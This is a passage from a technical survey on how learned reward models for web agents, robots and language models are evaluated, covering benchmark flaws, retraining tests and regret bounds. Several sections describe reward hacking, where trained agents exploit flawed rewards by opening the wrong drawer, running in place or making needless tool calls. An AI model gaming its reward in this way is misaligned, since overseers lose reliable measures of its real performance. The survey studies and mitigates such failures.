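A demonstration records one way to complete a task, but GitLab often has several routes to the same function. In one of Zhang and colleagues' GitLab cases, the agent has to create a milestone, and the candidate actions are opening "Issues" and opening "Project information". Web-Shepherd scored "Project information" higher because its checklist included finding the milestone option there. The paper counts this as an error because "Issues" leads there directly, but an avoidable detour is a much smaller mistake than a click that makes the task fail.

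*GUI-Libra* (2026) shows that scoring agents by how often they match a demonstration can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a page has two valid actions, only one of which the demonstrator took, and one invalid action. Agent A takes each valid action half the time. Agent B takes the demonstrated action 70% of the time and the invalid one 30% of the time. Agent B scores higher, 70% to 50%, even though agent A always takes a valid action.

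This can happen on real websites. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) tested agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks, both by comparing their actions with recorded demonstrations and by having a person judge whether they succeeded on live websites. Success rates were substantially higher in the live tests. GPT-4 also matched far fewer demonstrated steps than FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller fine-tuned model, but completed 4.4 percentage points more of the live tasks.

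WebRewardBench and WebPRMBench reduce this problem by removing alternative actions that might also work, though Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can't catch all of them. Stricter filtering would make the labels more reliable but the test easier, because the actions hardest to tell from the right one are often those that might also work.

The remaining wrong actions also differ from the right ones in ways unrelated to the page. In WebPRMBench, 20.3% of right actions type text into a field, compared with 8.3% of rejected ones. A rule that ignored the page and the goal and ranked actions only by type, with typing first, would have a pairwise accuracy of about 59% if the types in each pair were independent, compared with 50% for guessing.

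WebPRMBench favours short, direct attempts, and its annotators removed detours, so it contains few pages where an agent has made a mistake such as opening the wrong menu. It therefore also does little to test whether a reward model can identify the step that corrects the mistake. Kim and colleagues saw Web-Shepherd struggle with this in live runs, where it sometimes failed to account for earlier actions and led the agent to repeat them.

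### What a preference leaves out

A preference label ranks two actions but doesn't show how much their values differ. Suppose the right action succeeds 90% of the time on each of two pages, while the wrong action succeeds 88% of the time on the first page and 5% on the second. Both pages count equally in the score, but a reward model that is right only on the first page would do far more harm than one that is right only on the second.

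One of WebArbiter's mistakes only wasted a step. The agent had to open a to-do list, and WebArbiter preferred hovering over the link to clicking it because hovering seemed safer. Ordering the wrong product would also count as one mistake, though the agent might not be able to undo it. Repeated rollouts from each candidate step, as in the earlier web shop experiment, would measure how much harm each mistake does.

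The label also doesn't indicate whether the task is likely to succeed. If an agent has already sent a message to the wrong person, one next action can still be better than the others. A model that only compares pairs can't be used to detect that all five candidates are bad. Web-Shepherd's numerical scores could in principle be used this way. In a sample of 30 successful and 30 failed searches, they rose steadily in the successes and stayed fairly flat in the failures. But WebRewardBench checks only the order of the scores, so a model that gave 0.02 to the right action and 0.01 to the rest would get full marks. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, people instead label the effectiveness of each step on its own.

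### Comparing whole trajectories

Plan-RewardBench compares complete trajectories instead of tying the label to a single demonstrated step. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built it from 1,171 pairs of trajectories in which agents use software tools. A judge sees the same request and tools for both trajectories and chooses the better one. Two different routes can therefore both be good, and a mistake can count even if it only causes problems later.

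The tasks cover planning, recovery from errors, refusal of unsafe requests, and requests that the available tools cannot help with. Many of the worse trajectories are natural failures. Others are near misses that the researchers made by slightly changing a good trajectory, for example so that it ignores the user's revised budget. Pairs are usually similar in length, so a judge cannot do well just by favouring the longer one.

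The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averages 69.96%, compared with 50% for guessing. Several judges fall below 50% when the input exceeds 32,000 tokens, a serious limitation because the judge has to read two full trajectories. Some also favour unnecessary tool calls, or a completed plan that the user has since changed. An agent trained on those preferences could learn to do unnecessary work instead of following the user's latest request.

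Language models also supplied the labels. Three models scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and a separate comparison had to confirm the order of each pair. Two people then reviewed 291 pairs. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals. This suggests people can judge the pairs consistently, but it doesn't measure how often they agree with the models' labels.

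## Retraining: does a good score lead to a good agent?

A learned reward function is meant for training agents, so the most direct test is to train one with it. Researchers freeze the reward, train a new agent on it, and measure that agent's return under the true reward. In the EPIC paper's maze experiments, this test showed that two learned rewards were bad, even though their original agents had reached the goal without trouble.

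### The sampler and the relearner

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studies this failure in rewards learned from preferences. An agent called the sampler collects trajectories, and a simulated labeller compares pairs of short segments from them. A network learns a reward from the comparisons, the sampler trains on that reward, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the reward is frozen and a new agent, the relearner, trains on it from scratch. The labeller's preferences come from a known true reward, so the true return of both agents is easy to measure.

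In HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot learns to run forward, McKinney and colleagues varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward. Longer training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse.

The comparison data may explain why. In the 8-million-step data, nearly all the segments came from good running, while the 1-million-step data covered poor, mediocre and good running more evenly. A new agent starts out running badly, and a reward learned almost entirely from good running may give it little useful guidance. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, which they could test by adding segments of poor running to the 8-million-step data.

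Their second environment is a 20 by 20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner half. The researchers calculated a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward instead of training one, which removes most of the training noise. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same either way, so testing only the samplers would not have revealed the difference.

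The samplers mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons hardly constrained the rewards outside, and individual networks gave some outside cells very high scores by accident. Averaging across networks lowers these scores. If one network gives an outside cell 20 and the other four give it 0, the average is 4, below the 10 available inside.

A static score can also get worse without any harm to the relearner. In a 10 by 10 grid with a reward of 10 in one corner, the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards began to rise after 400,000 steps of sampler training. The relearners did not get significantly worse, and they did slightly better than their samplers. The extra errors apparently had little effect on the relearners' behaviour, but they might still affect an agent that started elsewhere in the grid.

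### Right on 99% of test steps

Suppose an agent starts in a cell between a goal and a corner. At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring cell, and every attempt lasts ten steps. The test data come from 100 attempts by a fairly good policy, with an average true return of 8.

| Step ends in | Share of test steps | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| Start | 19% | 0 | 0 |
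| Corner | 1% | 0 | 2 |

The learned reward equals the true reward on 99% of the test steps, and its mean absolute error is only 0.02. But the policy that maximizes it goes straight to the corner and stays there, earning a learned return of 20 and a true return of 0. Its regret is 10, the maximum possible. If the learned reward for the corner had been −2, the test error would have been the same, but the regret would have been zero because no agent would have gone there.

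Fluri, Lang and colleagues put the general point in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025): low training error does not guarantee low regret. A short calculation shows what a guarantee would require. Suppose every possible step makes up at least a share p of the test data, and the mean absolute error is δ. No single error can then exceed δ/p, so over T steps

$$\text{regret}\le \frac{2T\delta}{p}.$$

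The bound includes a factor of 2 because the learned reward may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one that the agent chooses. In the example, the bound is 2 × 10 × 0.02/0.01 = 40, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 10. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 would require a test error of 0.0005 or less. If the test data omit a possible step, p is 0 and the bound gives no guarantee.

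A correlation measured on familiar behaviour has the same weakness. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking as optimising a learned or hand-written reward that correlates with the true reward on the steps a base policy takes, but ending up with a lower true return than the base policy's. The example meets this definition, with a correlation of 0.88 and a fall in return from 8 to 0. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in language-model training.

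They also prove a limit on the damage. Let r be the correlation, and measure each change in average reward per step in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{learned gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The χ² term measures how far the new policy's distribution of steps has moved from the base policy's. In the example it is 99, because the agent now spends all its time on a step that made up 1% of the data. The learned reward rises by 2.88 standard deviations. The formula allows the true reward to fall by up to 2.11, and it falls by 2. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise large values of χ² during training, which improved the true return in all their environments. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains, the right strength for this penalty depends on r, so a developer must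 at least estimate how well the two rewards agree.

### Success and failure that rise together

Training an agent can also make a flawed reward look good if researchers measure only the agent's success rate. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using the Robometer reward model from the RoboValue comparison. For comparison, it ran the same training with the simulator's own measure of task completion as the reward, with five runs for each reward.

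| | Success | Opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Change with Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Change with the simulator's reward | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

A developer who looked only at success would think the Robometer training had worked. A static test also looked good, with a randomly chosen success scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time. The figure was only 53.9% for failures in which the agent opened the wrong drawer, but these made up only about 17% of all failures. In most of the others, the agent made little progress. These failures were easy to recognise and kept the overall figure high.

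Luo and colleagues explain the result with a model of training that maximises reward while staying close to the starting policy. If η is the strength of the optimisation, the share p(c) of attempts with outcome c initially changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\log p(c)}{d\eta}=\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r].$$

Retraining makes an outcome more common if its average score exceeds the average over all attempts. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 overall, so both outcomes should become more common at similar rates, even though successes scored slightly higher.

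This gives a quick check before training. The researchers run the initial policy, label its failures by type and see whether any type scores above the attempts it competes with. The check predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one block-stacking set-up that it flagged, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69%. However, someone has to think of the relevant type of failure first, and the nine studies cover only two tasks.

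The problem also appeared on a physical robot, where the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's reward. One fix worked in both settings. After each simulated attempt, the researchers returned every object the instruction didn't name to its original place, re-rendered the images, and had Robometer score those instead, so opening the wrong drawer earned no credit.

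### An accurate reward that teaches slowly

A reward can also rank every outcome correctly and still be a poor teacher. Suppose a language model writes answer A or answer B with equal probability, and A is better. Under policy-gradient training, the expected reward changes with the model's preference for A at the rate

$$p(1-p)(r_A-r_B),$$

where p is the probability of A. If the scores are 1 and 0, the rate is 0.25. If they are 0.51 and 0.49, it is 0.005, so the initial learning signal is fifty times weaker although both reward models are perfectly accurate. Multiplying the scores by 50 would fix this case. It would not be possible within a fixed range if the reward model had already used the extremes on answers that the language model almost never writes.

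In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this using reward variance, the variance of the scores across the answers a policy is likely to give. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls to a thousandth, this minimum time rises tenfold. The theorem covers language models that choose tokens in the usual way, but it assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

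In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on several reward models and used a separate, high-quality reward model as the true reward. They put all the scores on the same scale. The accuracy figures below are for pairs of answers written by the initial policy.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
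| Learned from other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward with its scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward, which kept the true ranking, raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from the learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse, so the best reward model depends partly on when training stops.

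Across the learned and squeezed rewards, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.834 with variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with the average of the two was highest, at 0.940. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to be both accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not hold in general.

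The size of the problem also depends on the training method. GRPO divides the scores by their spread within each group of attempts, so in the two-answer example the agent would learn at about the same speed from either reward model. Razin and colleagues mainly used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the spread. When a reward model is used only to pick the best of several finished answers, the spread doesn't matter and a perfectly accurate model is always optimal. Reward-guided search on web pages is closer to this case than to training.

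The evidence on accuracy from other work is mixed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance in language models, and reward models with similar accuracy produced different policies. Lee and colleagues' correlation in simulated robot tasks, mentioned earlier, was much stronger. They also found that agents were easier to train effectively with a learned score for partial progress than with a learned judgment of success or failure, and that using a continuous progress score rather than one with a few levels made little difference.

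### False positives in FOUNDER

*FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports both static scores and trained performance for the same rewards. The method turns a written instruction or a video into a goal state, then rewards an agent according to the predicted number of steps left to reach it. The agent trains inside a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action.

The table covers seven simulated movement tasks, such as standing and running. The static scores compare whole trajectories. For precision and recall, the researchers split the trajectories into good and bad, once by the true reward and once by the learned one. The last column is the average published training result on the same seven tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert.

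| Method | Rank correlation | Regret@1 | Precision | Recall | Trained performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOUNDER | 0.54 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| GenRL | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| WM-CLIP | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| GenRL with predicted distance | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| FOUNDER without predicted distance | −0.02 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

FOUNDER ranks first on rank correlation, regret@1 and precision, as it does in training, but WM-CLIP ranks first on recall. Wang and colleagues argue that false positives are much more harmful than false negatives. An agent seeks out high scores, so it will repeat a bad behaviour that wrongly receives one. If a good behaviour wrongly receives a low score, the agent can often learn another good one. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) also prioritises precision in robot training, but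 adds that a reward needs enough recall to provide a useful signal.

For example, the version of FOUNDER without predicted distance rewards the agent for looking similar to the goal state. On the running and walking tasks, the agent did well early in training, then got worse even as its learned reward kept rising. By the end, it was making running movements while staying almost in place.

On single tasks, the static scores can be badly misleading. FOUNDER's rank correlation on Walker Stand is −0.11, yet the trained agent matched the expert with a score of 1.01. GenRL's is −0.46 on Stickman Walk, and its agent still reached 0.83. A reward can lead an agent to good behaviour even if it ranks most other behaviour badly. The static test here also had an unusual advantage, because its trajectories came from agents already trained with these methods. A test run before training would have contained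 less of the behaviour that the rewards encouraged.

### Three kinds of reward in WorldArena 2.0

In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies with three kinds of reward and measured each policy's success in the same simulator. The first reward is a small network trained on 3,000 simulator trajectories. The second is a general vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, with no extra training. The third measures how similar the predicted image is to an image of the finished task. As in FOUNDER, they trained the policies inside world models, which here generate video of what the robot would see.

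The 42 training runs covered every combination of the three rewards, seven world models and two tasks. Each reward's figures are averages over the seven world models.

| Training | Click Bell | Adjust Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| Learned network | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Vision-language model | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Image similarity | 60.7% | 60.9% |
| Simulator's own reward and physics | 87.3% | 78.9% |

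The learned network gave the best result in 11 of the 14 combinations of task and world model, sometimes by less than half a point. The choice of world model affected success more than the choice of reward. With the learned network on Click Bell, success ranged from 52.5% to 75.0% depending on the world model, while the averages for the three rewards differed by less than six points.

The gap between the learned rewards and the simulator's own reward is hard to interpret because the run with the simulator's reward also used the simulator's physics instead of a world model. Jin and colleagues could not apply the true reward inside the world models, since it depends on exact object positions that a generated video does not contain. They also trained each combination only once and reported its best checkpoint's score on the same episodes they used to choose that checkpoint. This makes the scores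 somewhat too high and differences of a few points uncertain. All the policies had already learned from 1,000 expert demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these rewards could train an agent from scratch.

### Cost, chance and the choice of training method

A poor result after retraining may come from the training method rather than the reward, as in DERAIL's Branching task. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the algorithm, network design, amount of computation and other settings as possible influences. It also points out that if people's approval is used both to train the reward and to judge the final agent, an error that fools people will affect both the training and the evaluation and go unnoticed.

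Training another agent on the true reward, with the same method and budget, helps to separate these causes. If that agent also fails, the learned reward is probably not the main problem. The drawer experiment included this control. Without it, fine-tuning itself could have explained the rise in wrong-drawer failures.

Researchers also need several runs per reward, because training results vary by chance. One way to compare two rewards is to calculate how often randomly dividing the runs into two groups would give a difference at least as large as the one observed. With three runs each, there are only 20 possible divisions, so the two-sided p-value is 0.1 even if every run with one reward beats every run with the other. Five runs each give 252 divisions and a smallest p-value of 0.008, which Luo and colleagues obtained for the drawer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward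 Hacking* (2025) used only three runs to test its repaired rewards, but it trained new agents for longer than it had during the repair, which is useful because some faults appear only with extra optimisation.

These repetitions take a lot of time and computation. One training run on the drawer task takes 5,040 attempts, while the check before training takes between 120 and 512. In WorldArena 2.0, one training iteration takes up to 28.8 minutes on two high-end processors. Tests on physical robots are even slower, which is one reason they tend to cover few tasks and few competing rewards.

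The developers of a reward often run these tests themselves. Liang and colleagues report that policies trained with their Robometer succeeded about 2.5 times as often as those trained with RoboReward. In *RynnValue* (2026), online training over four real-robot tasks reached 72.5% success with RynnValue, 52.5% with Robometer and 48.8% with a reward given only for success. Yet on RoboValue, Robometer-4B was better at tracking progress, and RynnValue-4B was better only at telling instructions apart. The training results could mean that understanding the instruction matters more than tracking progress, or that the RynnValue team's settings suited its own model.

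Many researchers therefore retrain only on their most promising rewards. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026), on robot manipulation, says it is impractical to train an agent on every version of its reward model. It instead compares the versions on 250 recorded attempts with human scores for partial success, and uses the results to decide how much data to train the final reward models on before they are used to train agents. The recordings come from two policies that supplied none of the reward models' training data, so the test checks performance on unfamiliar behaviour, but it can't include behaviour that an agent discovers only while training on the new reward.
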